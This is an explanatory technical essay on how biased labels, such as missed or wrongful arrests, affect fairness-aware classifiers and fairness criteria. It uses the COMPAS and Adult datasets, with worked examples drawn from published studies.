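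Write L1 for the ordinary loss of a prediction if the label is positive, and L0 if it is negative. The corrected losses, C1 for a recorded positive and C0 for a recorded negative, must satisfy

- (1−m) × C1 + m × C0 = L1, for people who are truly positive
- f × C1 + (1−f) × C0 = L0, for people who are truly negative.

Solving the two equations gives

C1 = [(1−f) × L1 − m × L0] / (1−m−f) and C0 = [(1−m) × L0 − f × L1] / (1−m−f).

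Return to the second group in the earlier example of a model that is fair in truth and unfair on paper. Of its 1,000 members, 500 reoffend, police arrest 200 of them, and the model flags 70% of reoffenders and 30% of everyone else. Here m is 60% and f is zero. Counting each mistake as 1:

| Record and prediction | People | Ordinary loss each | Corrected loss each | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
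| Arrested, flagged | 140 | 0 | −1.5 | −210 |
| Arrested, not flagged | 60 | 1 | 2.5 | 150 |
| Not arrested, flagged | 360 | 1 | 1 | 360 |
| Not arrested, not flagged | 440 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary loss gives 420 mistakes, while the corrected loss gives the true number, 300 (150 missed reoffenders and 150 false alarms). The correction doesn't change any individual label, and the analyst still doesn't know who the hidden recidivists are.

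The correction is accurate only if the rates are. An analyst who put m at 50% would count 340 mistakes. Errors in the rates matter most when m + f is close to 1, because the formulas divide by 1−m−f. Wang and colleagues flipped 55% of men's positive labels and 35% of men's negative labels in their main test on Adult, so the divisor was 0.1. Underestimating it by 0.05 would double the corrected losses. This probably helps explain why their accuracy on Adult fell so much when they estimated the rates by confident learning.

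### How peer loss avoids the flip rates

Peer loss, which Liu and Guo introduced in 2020, takes a model's loss on each person and subtracts its loss on a random pair, made up of one randomly chosen person's features and another's label. A model that ignores the features gains nothing, because it does as well on random pairs as on real ones.

If the loss counts mistakes, the average peer loss is −2 times the covariance between prediction and label. The earlier formula for group-dependent flips then implies

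covariance with recorded labels = (1−m−f) × covariance with true labels.

Within each group, the flips shrink every model's score by the same factor, so the best model stays the same. In the example, the model's true error rate is 30% and the rate expected by chance is 50%, so its true score is −20 points. Measured against arrest records, its error rate is 38% in group 1 and 42% in group 2. Chance is still 50%, so the scores are −12 and −8 points, or 0.6 and 0.4 times the true score.

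So an analyst with a single group doesn't need the flip rates. With two groups, the analyst needs some information about them, because without an adjustment the model would give more weight to fitting group 1. Wang and colleagues' group-weighted peer loss divides each group's loss by that group's value of 1−m−f, so it needs only this one number per group rather than both flip rates.

Peer loss maximizes the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. This minimizes the total number of mistakes only when half of the true labels are positive. When positives are rare, it can favour a different model from the one that makes the fewest mistakes. To compensate, the analyst multiplies the term subtracted in the loss by a constant. The correct constant depends on the flip rates and the true base rate, so researchers tune it on recorded data, and 0.3 worked best on Adult.

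### Adjusting fairness constraints as well

Wang and colleagues, who also showed that fairness constraints on flipped labels can do harm, tried to correct the constraints. They estimate each group's true positive rate with

true TPR = (1−m) × recorded TPR + m × recorded FPR,

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. This formula conflicts with their own model of flips. Suppose half of a group is truly positive, 30% of labels are flipped in each direction, and a model predicts every true label correctly. Its recorded rates are 70% and 30%, and the formula gives a true positive rate of 58% instead of 100%. In a second group with no flips it gives 100%, so a perfect model would appear to violate equal opportunity by 42 points.

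The correct conversion depends on how many recorded labels are true. If u is the share of recorded positives who are truly positive and v is the share of recorded negatives who are truly positive, then

true TPR = [(1−v) × recorded TPR − (1−u) × recorded FPR] / (u−v).

In the example, u is 0.7 and v is 0.3, and the result is 100%. The constraints that Wang and colleagues use with peer loss rely on the same mistaken formula.

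Their experiments still show smaller gaps. They flipped labels in the training data and tested on the original recorded labels, so the results show how well the methods undo artificial flips. This table gives accuracy and the largest gap in true or false positive rates when the methods used the actual flip rates:

| Dataset | No correction | Corrected loss | Group-weighted peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
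| Adult, by sex | 76.1%, 8.4 points | 81.2%, 1.5 | 77.0%, 1.2 |
| COMPAS, by race | 60.7%, 3.0 | 61.7%, 0.5 | 63.8%, 1.8 |
| COMPAS, by race and sex | 53.7%, 12.9 | 65.7%, 0.9 | 60.3%, 1.4 |
| COMPAS, violent rearrest, by race and sex | 52.2%, 7.2 | 53.1%, 4.8 | 55.6%, 2.1 |

Neither loss was consistently more accurate. Accuracy typically varied by 3 to 5 points between runs, and each figure averages only five runs, so small differences mean little. With estimated flip rates, peer loss was 75.1% accurate on Adult, slightly worse than predicting a low income for everyone.

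The benefit also depended on how common the flips were. When Wang and colleagues flipped only 10% of women's labels in Adult, the corrected loss increased the gap from 3.9 points to 5.2, while peer loss reduced it to 1.4. At 40%, the corrected loss left a gap of 1.1 points, compared with 3.1 for peer loss and 5.1 for no correction. If real flip rates are modest, the corrected loss may widen the gap instead of narrowing it.

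### B-FARL: learning the size of the correction

*Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) introduces a loss called B-FARL that requires neither flip rates nor an explicit fairness constraint. It replaces the random pairs in peer loss with an average. If 20% of a group's labels are positive, the chance term for each member is 20% of the loss for a positive label plus 80% of the loss for a negative one. Each group has its own weight and its own strength for this term. The loss also allows for sampling bias that leaves too few positive cases from the disadvantaged group in the data.

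Zhang and colleagues show that the result splits into the loss on the true labels, a penalty when one group's average loss exceeds the other's, and a remainder that is zero if the weights and strengths are right. The right values depend on the flip rates. The method tries to find these values by alternating between updating the model and updating the weights and strengths, but both steps use the biased training data, which is not enough to determine the flip rates.

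The analysis also assumes that features are unrelated to the group. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and it is clearly false for Adult, whose columns reveal sex.

B-FARL was tested on Adult, COMPAS and German by flipping training labels at average rates between 10% and 50% and treating the original labels as the truth. It generally had the highest F1 score. On COMPAS it came closest to a model trained on unflipped labels, while on Adult the group-weighted peer loss did almost as well. B-FARL took 0.8 minutes, compared with 20.5 for peer loss. On artificial data with no bias to correct, B-FARL and an ordinary model both had an F1 score of 98.5%, so the adjustment did little harm when it was unnecessary.

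Sulaiman and Roy describe two later methods that relax some of these assumptions. A 2022 framework by Wu and co-authors covers label flips that depend on a person's features. In a 2023 method by Tjandra and Wiens, an expert checks a small subset of the labels, and the model learns the pattern of errors from that subset and uses the pattern to weight the rest of the data. This is practical for medical records, where a doctor can review a patient's chart, but not for undetected crime.

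## Does fairness on recorded labels mean fairness on true ones?

Fairness on recorded labels sometimes means fairness on true ones. If the only errors are missed positives, such as reoffenders whom police never arrest, and the chance of a miss depends only on the group, then a model with equal true positive rates across groups on the recorded labels also has equal rates on the true ones. Under further conditions, requiring equal true positive rates during training also recovers the most accurate model for the true labels. If the data also contain false positives, the same requirement can harm a group whose labels were correct. A model that is calibrated across groups on biased labels is almost always miscalibrated on the true ones.

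### When a constraint recovers the best model

Fairness constraints usually reduce accuracy because they can rule out the model that makes the fewest mistakes. But if the recorded labels are biased, the model that best matches them may not be the one that best matches the true labels. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, asked when adding a fairness constraint to training on biased labels would produce the best model for the true ones.

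Blum and Stangl assume that group 1's labels are correct and that each true positive in group 2 is mislabeled as negative with probability m. They also assume that the best possible model flags the same share of both groups and is wrong about a share e of people, with errors as common among the people it flags as among the rest. Together these assumptions imply that the groups have equal true base rates. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that this is not always realistic, but point to crimes that groups commit at similar rates even though police arrest their members at very different rates.

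For example, suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 500 of whom reoffend. The best model flags 500 people in each group, including 400 of the reoffenders, so it is wrong about 20% of people. Police arrest every reoffender in group 1 but only half of those in group 2. Of the 500 people the model flags in group 2, 200 were arrested and 300 were not, so a model trained to minimize mistakes on the recorded labels would flag none of them.

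| Model | Recorded mistakes | True mistakes | Recorded true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model for the true labels | 550 | 400 | 80% and 80% |
| Same in group 1, flags nobody in group 2 | 450 | 700 | 80% and 0% |
| Flags nobody | 750 | 1,000 | 0% and 0% |

Ordinary training produces the second model. Equal opportunity rules it out, because a model that flags nobody in group 2 must also flag nobody in group 1, where that would cause many errors on the recorded labels. Training with this constraint produces the best model instead.

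The proof has two steps. First, the best model satisfies the constraint on the biased data, because the flips remove the same share of reoffenders on both sides of its cut-off. Second, no other model that satisfies the constraint has fewer recorded mistakes. If another model misses some people the best model flags and also flags some it does not, part of both changes can be undone in a way that keeps the true positive rate fixed and lowers the number of recorded mistakes. The resulting model differs from the best one only by flagging fewer people or only by flagging more, and by the same amount in both groups. Its recorded mistakes lie on a straight line between those of the best model and those of a model that flags nobody (or everybody), so the minimum is at one end.

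The best model is at the lower end if group 2 is small enough and the features predict the outcome well enough. For flips alone, Blum and Stangl's condition simplifies to

w × m < (1 − 2e) / (2 × (1 − e)),

where w is group 2's share of the population. The largest tolerable m is then:

| Error rate of the best model | Group 2 is a third of the population | Group 2 is half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | any | 89% |
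| 20% | any | 75% |
| 30% | 86% | 57% |
| 35% | 69% | 46% |

These limits assume that police catch every reoffender in group 1. If police miss reoffenders in both groups, then by the same algebra the average share missed has to stay below the right-hand side of the formula. With an error rate of 35%, roughly what models achieve on COMPAS, that limit is 23%. Arrest records probably miss far more than that for most offences, and the constrained model with the fewest recorded mistakes would then flag nobody. An analyst can avoid this by lowering the cut-off, and equal true positive rates in the records would still mean equal rates on the true outcomes, but the theorem would no longer guarantee the most accurate model.

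Equalized odds does worse because it excludes the best model in the example. That model's recorded false positive rate is 20% in group 1 and 40% in group 2, since 200 of the 300 flagged people without an arrest are hidden recidivists.

Blum and Stangl also consider giving more weight to group 2's recorded positives until both groups have the same weighted base rate, which takes a weight of 3 in the example. Among the people the best model flags in group 2, the 200 arrests then count as 600, against 300 people without one, so the trained model flags these people again. The decisions are correct, but the weighted data understate the risk, implying a 67% chance of reoffending when the true figure is 80%.

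Reweighting can fail if some people are also missing from the data. Suppose group 2 has 200 true positives and 600 true negatives, but half the positives are recorded as negative and two thirds of the negatives are missing. The data then contain 100 recorded positives among 400 people. If group 1's base rate is also 25%, the recorded rates already match, so reweighting changes nothing. Judged by the recorded labels, a model that flags nobody in group 2 makes 100 mistakes in that group, the same number as a perfect model. Equal opportunity still recovers the right model here if group 1 is large enough.

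### Demographic parity, flipped labels and missing people

Blum and Stangl conclude that demographic parity cannot recover the best model, but their counterexample removes people from the data instead of flipping labels. Suppose half of each group is truly positive, a model can identify them perfectly, and half of group 2's positives are missing from the data. Of 1,000 people in group 2, 750 remain, and the best model flags 250 of them, or a third, compared with half of group 1. Because these rates differ, demographic parity on the remaining data rules out the best model. One way to restore parity would be to also flag 125 people in group 2 who are truly negative.

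Flips are different because they leave everyone in the data with the same features. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model's demographic parity gap is therefore the same on the biased data as on the true data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) derives a condition for recovery under demographic parity, which for flips alone reduces to the one above for equal opportunity. So when the only problem is missed positives and the other assumptions hold, demographic parity works whenever equal opportunity does. The condition seems less reliable when people are missing, because the counterexample satisfies it even though the best model there violates parity on the data.

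In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan generated artificial data with equal base rates, added increasing amounts of label bias or selection bias, and trained several models on the result, including an ordinary classifier, one trained on reweighted data, and one penalized for violating demographic parity. When they scored the models on unbiased test data, fairness and accuracy rose together instead of trading off.

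Under selection bias, the penalized and reweighted models overcorrected and moved away from the fair outcome. The exception was a model that stayed accurate and fair by using a penalty computed on a separate, unbiased sample without labels. The penalty needs no labels because demographic parity depends only on who is in the population and whom the model flags, and such a sample is often easier to get than clean labels.

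These simulations show that a constraint can improve accuracy, but Wick and colleagues made the base rates equal, so the true labels satisfied demographic parity by design. Favier and colleagues tested other methods in a similar experiment, also with equal base rates. The method that worked best against label bias trains the classifier against a second model that predicts each person's group from the classifier's output, but it too did badly under selection bias. Their theory implies that reweighting should work better against selection bias than against label bias, but in their tests it handled neither well, and they could not explain why.

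### Weaker assumptions and their price

Sharma and Deshpande relaxed several of Blum and Stangl's assumptions. The original proof requires the same error rate e for everyone, while theirs allows it to vary from person to person, as long as it never exceeds a limit below 50% and the base rates stay equal. They observe that label flips preserve the order of risks within a group, so a fairness constraint only moves each group's cut-off. Recovery succeeds if both cut-offs fall in the gap between people who are probably negative and those who are probably positive.

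Real risks have no such empty stretch, but Sharma and Deshpande create one by letting the model abstain. If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for a mistake, the best such model decides only when a person's true risk is below 20% or above 80%. If that model has equal true positive rates across groups among the people it decides about, training on biased data with an equal opportunity constraint gives those people the same predictions. The guarantee is useful when most cases are clear, but for reoffending it would cover only a small part of the population, because few people have risks that extreme.

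They also have a result for restricted types of model, such as logistic regression. It requires the best model of that type to stay the best when the true probabilities change by a small amount, set by ε. For flips alone, the condition becomes w × m ≤ ε. Their illustration sets ε to 0.05, so for a group that makes up half the population, the result covers flip rates only up to 10%.

Bias can also build up over the stages between an offence and an arrest record. If each stage loses 30% of the group 2 reoffenders who reach it, three stages lose 66% of the group's reoffenders and four lose 76%. With two equal groups, a best model that is wrong about 20% of people, and no losses in group 1, the limit is 75%, so the losses pass it at the fourth stage.

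Most of these results still assume equal base rates, and Favier and colleagues found a way to check whether that is compatible with the data. Write r again for a person's recorded chance of a positive label. If flips depend only on the true label and the group, and m + f is below 1, each group's true base rate must lie between

(mean r − lowest r) / (1 − lowest r) and (mean r) / (highest r).

A group whose recorded chances range from 10% to 80%, with a mean of 40%, could have a true base rate anywhere from 33% to 50%. If the possible true base rates for two groups do not overlap, their true base rates cannot be equal under this kind of flip.

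Adult probably fails the test, because no single base rate fits both women and men. Some women, such as those with large capital gains, are almost certain to have a positive label, so the upper limit for women is barely above 11%. Some men are almost certain to have a negative label, so the lower limit for men is barely below 30%. COMPAS could pass, because rearrest is harder to predict. If recorded risks ran from 15% to 80% in both groups, the corrected recidivism rates of 43% and 30% would allow true rates of 33% to 54% for Black defendants and 18% to 38% for white defendants. Both groups could then have a true rate of 35%, but passing the test wouldn't prove that they do.

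### How a constraint can harm the group with correct labels

Everything so far about equal opportunity depends on the direction of the flips. Write u for the share of a group's recorded positives who are truly positive. Sharma and Deshpande show that

recorded true positive rate = u × true positive rate + (1 − u) × false positive rate,

where both rates on the right are the true ones. If nobody has a false positive label, u is 1 and the recorded rate is correct.

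Now suppose two groups of 1,000 each have 500 true positives. Group 1's labels are correct, but in group 2, 100 of the 500 true negatives are recorded as positive. Ordinary training can still find a perfect model if the features allow it, because most labels for each kind of person are right. That model's recorded true positive rate is 100% in group 1 and 500/600, or 83%, in group 2. To satisfy equal opportunity on the recorded labels, the change that loses the least accuracy is to miss one in six of group 1's true positives, about 83 people. The constraint therefore makes a model that was fair and accurate on the true labels worse for the group with no label errors.

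Wang and colleagues give an example with flips in both directions. It has four types of people, and the model cannot use group membership. A quarter of group 2's labels are wrong:

| Type | Group 1: true label | Group 2: true label | Group 2: recorded positive, negative | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negative (100 people) | Negative (300) | 75, 225 | Negative |
| 2 | Negative (100) | Positive (100) | 75, 25 | Positive |
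| 3 | Positive (100) | Positive (100) | 75, 25 | Negative |
| 4 | Positive (100) | Positive (100) | 75, 25 | Positive |

The recorded true positive rate is 50% in both groups, so the model appears to satisfy equal opportunity. On the true labels, the rate is 50% in group 1 and 67% in group 2. Without the equal opportunity constraint, a model trained on both groups together would be right about everyone in group 1 and 83% of group 2. The constraint lowers accuracy in group 1 to 50% and does not improve accuracy in group 2.

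Another of their examples is less convincing. In it, 70% of group 2's true negatives are recorded as positive, and the constrained model they describe is only 50% accurate for group 1. But flagging everyone would also satisfy the constraint, with fewer errors on the recorded labels, and ordinary training on the combined data would flag everyone anyway. Group 1 is harmed in this example by sharing a model with a badly labeled group, not by the fairness constraint.

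How much this matters for arrests depends on what share of recorded recidivists did not reoffend. For a model that flags 70% of reoffenders and 30% of everyone else, a group's recorded true positive rate falls from 70% to 66% if 10% of its recorded recidivists did not reoffend. It falls to about 59% if 29% did not, as in the earlier example of wrongful arrests.

### Calibration on biased labels

Calibration is especially sensitive to label bias, because ordinary training tends to produce models that are calibrated across groups on whatever labels they learn from. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, whose 2025 theorem supports the earlier point about calibration and unequal flip rates, split the resulting gap into two parts. For a yes-or-no label and people with a given score, write r_g for the recorded rate of positives in group g, with flip rates m_g and f_g. Without the subscript, the letters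 refer to both groups together. The difference between the group's true rate and the overall true rate is

(r_g − r) / (1 − m_g − f_g) + [(r − f_g) / (1 − m_g − f_g) − (r − f) / (1 − m − f)].

The first part is the miscalibration an auditor can see in the records, scaled up by the flips. The second comes from the difference in flip rates, and it remains even if calibration on the records is perfect.

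In the earlier example, a recorded rate of 24% meant a true rate of 40% in group 1 and 60% in group 2. The first part is zero because the recorded rates match. If police arrest half of all reoffenders overall, the formula gives an overall true rate of 48% at that score, so the second part is 40% − 48% = −8 points for group 1 and 60% − 48% = +12 points for group 2. If both groups have the same number of people at that score, the overall true rate is actually 50%. The formula is slightly off because the proof applies the average flip rates at every score, although the mix of groups among reoffenders can change from one score to another. This error doesn't affect the 20-point difference between the groups.

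A score calibrated on biased labels can be calibrated on true ones only by coincidence. Each group's true rate is a straight-line function of its recorded rate, so if the two groups' lines differ, their true rates match at no more than one recorded rate. For example, if m is 40% and f is 0 in group 1, and m is 60% and f is 20% in group 2, a recorded rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of 50% in both groups. But a recorded rate of 24% corresponds to a true rate of 40% in group 1 and 20% in group 2.

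### A penalty for hidden miscalibration

To reduce the gap, Zhang and colleagues penalize the model if a person's group still helps to predict the true label once the score is known. Their measure is conditional mutual information, which is zero when the model is calibrated across groups. The true labels are unknown, so the method relies on flip rates, much as loss correction does:

1. Train two small models to predict the true label, one from the score alone and one from the score and the group. The flip rates convert their predictions into recorded rates, which the method can compare with the data.
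2. Estimate each small model's loss on the true labels, again using the flip rates.
3. Subtract the second loss from the first, multiply the difference by a chosen constant and add it to the main model's loss.
4. Update the main model and repeat.

If the true rates at some score are 40% and 60% in two equally sized groups, the two losses are 0.693 and 0.673. The difference of 0.020 implies that the groups' rates are on average at most 10 points from the overall rate. In this example, each is exactly 10 points from the overall rate of 50%.

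The main tests used Adult and a version of the newer census income data with three income bands. The researchers treated the original labels as true, then relabeled 75% of high-earning women in Adult as low-income. In the census data, they moved 75% of one group's labels to a different band. The table shows the calibration gap for a model trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss. This gap is the average distance, in percentage points, between a group's true rate and the overall rate at similar scores.

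| Flip rates | Adult: no penalty | Adult: with penalty | Census income: no penalty | Census income: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 2.9 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Estimated | 2.6 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 7.9 |

With known flip rates, the penalty nearly halved the gap on Adult, and the model also ranked people slightly better. A model trained on the original labels had a gap of 1.3 points, so there was little room for further improvement. But these results are for cross-entropy, which did unusually well on Adult; across the study's seven loss functions, the average gap on that dataset fell only from 2.6 to 2.3 points.

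The results are also imprecise, since each figure averages only three runs. For the two Adult results with known rates, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4 points, which give 95% intervals of about 2.2 to 3.6 points without the penalty and 0.6 to 2.6 with it. These intervals overlap. With estimated rates, the improvement on Adult is well within the variation between runs, but the deterioration on the census data is not.

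The researchers also chose the models' settings with clean labels in the table's first row and with flipped labels in the second. A separate test on Adult used only clean labels to choose settings and flipped 60% of women's labels in both directions. The penalty reduced the gap from 9.3 points to 2.2 with known flip rates and to 6.1 with estimated ones. When 80% were flipped, it reduced the gap from 9.0 to 4.7 with known rates but raised it to 10.1 with estimated ones. These conditions are extreme, because most of the women's labels are wrong and the recorded risks run in the opposite order to the true ones. Confident learning, which was used to estimate the rates, is poorly suited to such conditions. Still, the penalty clearly depends on accurate flip rates, which cannot be determined from the recorded labels alone.

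### Which criterion survives which errors

The formulas above determine whether a model that satisfies a criterion on the recorded data also satisfies it in truth:

| Error in the data | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Calibration across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed positives only, at different rates by group | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| False positives only, at different rates by group | Yes | No | No | No |
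| Both, at different rates by group | Yes | No | No | No |
| Both, at the same rates in each group | Yes | Not guaranteed | Only if base rates are equal | Yes |
| Flips that also depend on features | Yes | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Correct labels, but positives missing from one group | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that is fair on recorded labels would be fair on true ones only by coincidence. But if the only labeling errors are false positives, every recorded negative is a true negative, so an analyst could instead equalize the model's false positive rates across groups.

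For recidivism, equal opportunity is the most defensible of the criteria that use labels, because missed offences probably far outnumber wrongful arrests if Y* means any new offence. It loses that advantage if police and the model respond to the same features, such as a long criminal record. Income labels contain errors in both directions, so demographic parity is the only criterion an analyst can check reliably. Imposing it on the Adult dataset would still make a model misclassify some people's true incomes if men's and women's true base rates differ.

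## How much label bias would overturn a fairness finding?

When nobody can estimate the flip rates, an analyst can still ask how large they would have to be to reverse a conclusion. For COMPAS, the answer depends heavily on which conclusion is being tested. Twenty hidden reoffenders among 2,454 white defendants could be enough to reject the claim that a score means the same thing for both races. But no number of hidden white reoffenders could overturn ProPublica's finding that the tool rates white reoffenders as low risk more often than Black ones, unless Black defendants' labels are wrong as well. Similar tests on training data show that changing a few labels can reverse a model's prediction for some individuals.

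### Moving hidden recidivists within the table

Statisticians call this approach sensitivity analysis. They set an unknown quantity to a series of values, rather than estimating it, and work out what would follow from each. In 2020 Fogliato and colleagues applied it to hidden recidivists. In their main analysis, they assume that police never arrest the wrong person, that Black defendants' labels are correct, and that some white defendants reoffended without being rearrested. The analyst chooses how many white defendants are in this last group. Since nobody knows who they are, Fogliato and colleagues consider every way of dividing them between defendants the tool flagged and defendants it did not.

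Write h for the number of hidden recidivists, and k for the number of them with a medium or high score, which counts as a flag. With the counts that ProPublica published for white defendants, the corrected table is:

| | Low score | Medium or high score |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,139 − (h − k) | 349 − k |
| Reoffended | 461 + (h − k) | 505 + k |

Each hidden recidivist moves down a row but stays in the same column, because the correction changes the person's outcome and not their score. The three disputed measures follow directly:

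- false positive rate = (349 − k) / (1,488 − h)
- false negative rate = (461 + h − k) / (966 + h)
- precision = (505 + k) / 854

For a fixed h, raising k lowers both error rates and raises precision. The extremes therefore occur when the tool flagged none of the hidden recidivists (k = 0) or all of them (k = h):

| | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | (349 − h) / (1,488 − h) | 349 / (1,488 − h) |
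| False negative rate | 461 / (966 + h) | (461 + h) / (966 + h) |
| Precision | 505 / 854 | (505 + h) / 854 |

These formulas hold up to h = 349. Beyond that, the tool cannot have flagged all the hidden recidivists, because it flagged only 349 white defendants with no rearrest.

### What if white and Black defendants reoffend equally often?

The recorded recidivism rates are 39% for white defendants and 51% for Black defendants. If another 12% of white defendants reoffended without a rearrest, the true rates would be equal. This hidden share of 0.12 is about 294 people. It is a share of all white defendants, so it differs from the flip rate m, which would be 294 out of 1,260 reoffenders, or 23%. (In Barenstein's corrected file the rates are 30% and 43%, so the hidden share would have to be about 13%.)

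One might expect the gaps in error rates to shrink once the groups reoffend equally often, since a common defence of COMPAS attributes those gaps to unequal recidivism. Fogliato and colleagues found that most allocations make them larger:

| | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants, recorded | 44.8% | 28.0% | 63.0% |
| White defendants, recorded | 23.5% | 47.7% | 59.1% |
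| White, tool flagged none of the 294 | 29.2% | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| White, tool flagged 69 | 23.5% | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| White, tool flagged 154 | 16.3% | 47.7% | 77.2% |
| White, tool flagged all 294 | 4.6% | 36.6% | 93.6% |

The gap in false positive rates grows if the tool flagged more than 23.5% of the hidden recidivists, because removing them from the recorded non-recidivists then lowers the recorded false positive rate of 23.5%. The gap in false negative rates grows if the tool flagged fewer than 52.3% of them, because adding them to the recorded recidivists then lowers the recorded true positive rate of 52.3%. Both gaps grow if the share flagged is between these two limits.

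No allocation of the 294 people shrinks both gaps. The tool flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, and in each group

share flagged = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

If both groups truly reoffend at the same rate, the weighted average of the gaps in true and false positive rates must equal the gap in the share flagged, which is 24 points. The recorded gaps are 20 and 21 points, so at least one of the true gaps must be larger than recorded. Equal reoffending would therefore make the tool's unequal error rates harder to defend.

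### Which COMPAS findings are fragile?

The same formulas give the smallest number of hidden white recidivists that could reverse each finding, if Black defendants' labels are correct:

| Finding from the records | Hidden white recidivists needed | Where they would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| Precision is lower for white defendants | 33 (1.3%) | All flagged |
| False positive rate is higher for Black defendants | 710 (29%) | None flagged |
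| False negative rate is higher for white defendants | No number is enough | |

The last finding holds because counting people who reoffended without being rearrested lowers the false negative rate only if the tool had flagged them. Even if all 349 white defendants who were flagged but not rearrested had reoffended, the false negative rate for white defendants would still be 35%, compared with 28% for Black defendants.

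Undetected reoffending by Black defendants could overturn either finding about error rates, but not both at once. The false positive rate for Black defendants would fall to the white level if 502 of them (14%) had reoffended without being rearrested and the tool had flagged them all. Their false negative rate would then also fall, to 22%, which would widen the gap with white defendants on that measure. If the tool had both of the recorded white error rates for Black defendants, it would have flagged at most 52% of them, however many had reoffended, but it flagged 59%.

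Much less label bias can overturn a finding of calibration across groups. A chi-squared test checks whether the groups' recidivism rates at each score differ by more than chance would produce. Fogliato and colleagues found that as few as 20 hidden white recidivists can make COMPAS fail this test, or 30 under a proportionality limit on how they are spread across scores. So few can be enough because they could all have the same score. Suppose 150 white defendants share a score and 45 of them, or 30%, were rearrested. If 20 of the others are hidden recidivists, the rate rises to 43%, an increase of more than three standard errors.

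That is a worst case, but they also show that if 7% of white defendants, about 172 people, are hidden recidivists, calibration fails however those people are distributed. The scores stay the same while the number of white reoffenders rises by 18%, so the reoffending rate has to rise at some scores. Northpointe's defence of COMPAS relied on similar precision for the two groups, so it depends on police missing about the same share of reoffenders in both.

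Fogliato and colleagues also calculated bounds on the AUC, the chance that a random reoffender has a higher score than a random non-reoffender. Random scores would give 0.5. The AUC is highest if the hidden recidivists have the highest scores among people without a rearrest, and lowest if they have the lowest scores. With a hidden share of 0.05, the AUC could be from 0.63 to 0.76. With a share of 0.12, the range is 0.51 to 0.84, so the tool could be almost useless at ranking white defendants or quite good at it. Both ranges include 0.70, the minimum for a satisfactory AUC under a rule of thumb that Northpointe cited and ProPublica quotes.

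### Pennsylvania: when errors could explain a failed test

In COMPAS, hidden recidivists could break a calibration test that the tool passes. Fogliato and colleagues also analysed criminal justice data from Pennsylvania, where they could have the opposite effect. There the test was a regression of the form

log odds of rearrest = a + b × score + c × (1 if white, 0 if Black).

If the scores are calibrated across the two groups, c is zero. In the Pennsylvania data it was negative, which means that white people had fewer rearrests than Black people with the same score. For example, if c were −0.2 and half the Black people with some score had a rearrest, the figure for white people would be 45%. By this test, the tool overestimates white people's risk. (One sentence in the paper describes the direction the other way round, but the sign of the coefficient supports this reading, and so does the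 fact that adding white recidivists removes the problem.)

If 1,001 white recidivists, or 6.9%, had escaped rearrest, the apparent miscalibration would disappear. This number seems modest, given how few drug offences lead to arrest. But it has to be an excess over the Black group, because if recidivists in both groups escaped rearrest at the same rate, the recorded gap would shrink. Surveys showing higher arrest rates for Black drug offenders suggest that there is some excess, but they don't show how large it is among people with court records in Pennsylvania.

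### Are the worst cases plausible?

The extreme values depend on odd assumptions about which reoffenders police missed. The false positive rate among white defendants would be 4.6% only if the tool had flagged all 294 reoffenders whom police missed, yet it flagged only about half of those they caught. The AUC would be 0.51 only if the missed reoffenders were the people with the lowest risk scores. Fogliato and colleagues describe the worst cases as overly conservative.

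The obvious way to narrow the bounds is to assume that flips are group-dependent, so that white reoffenders are equally likely to escape arrest whatever their score. The tool must then have flagged the same share of hidden recidivists as of recorded ones, 52.3%, which is about 154 of the 294. Every measure now has a single value. The false negative rate stays at 47.7%, the false positive rate falls to 16% and precision rises to 77%. The AUC has a formula too. Write v for the share of recorded non-recidivists who reoffended, here 294 out of 1,488, or 20%. When a comparison happens to involve one of them, both people are reoffenders and the result is a coin toss, so

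true AUC = 0.5 + (recorded AUC − 0.5) / (1 − v).

A recorded AUC of 0.70 would mean a true one of about 0.75.

Group-dependent flips are themselves doubtful for arrests, but two weaker assumptions also narrow the range considerably:

1. Police catch flagged reoffenders at least as often as unflagged ones. This seems likely if a long criminal record attracts police attention as well as a high score. It means that the tool flagged at most 52.3% of the hidden recidivists.
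2. Among white defendants without a rearrest, the tool flagged those who reoffended at least as often as those who did not. This requires only that the scores aren't worse than useless for undetected crime. It means that the tool flagged at least 23.5% of them.

With 294 hidden recidivists, the false positive rate for white defendants is between 16% and 23%, the false negative rate between 48% and 54%, and precision between 67% and 77%. If only white defendants' labels are wrong, and wrong in this plausible way, ProPublica's figures understate the gaps between white and Black defendants in both error rates. The tool's flags would also be more reliable for white defendants than for Black defendants, whose recorded precision is 63%.

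The assumption that Black defendants' labels are correct matters at least as much as the allocation. Fogliato and colleagues extend their method to errors in both groups. If police missed 23% of reoffenders in each group, regardless of their scores, the false positive rates would be 32% for Black defendants and 16% for white defendants, a gap of 16 points compared with 21 in the records. The gap in false negative rates would stay at 20 points, and precision would be 82% for Black defendants and 77% for white defendants. Hidden recidivists can therefore widen or narrow the gap in false positive rates, depending on how they divide between the groups.

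Fawkes, Fishman and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, made it easier to try different assumptions. An analyst supplies a causal graph, a limit on how many labels are wrong and any further assumptions, and their software searches for the highest and lowest values of a fairness measure that fit the data. The only data it needs are each person's group, recorded label and prediction. If the search stops early, the bounds are still valid but wider than necessary. On COMPAS, the software's results matched those from the formulas of Fogliato and colleagues at every point tested.

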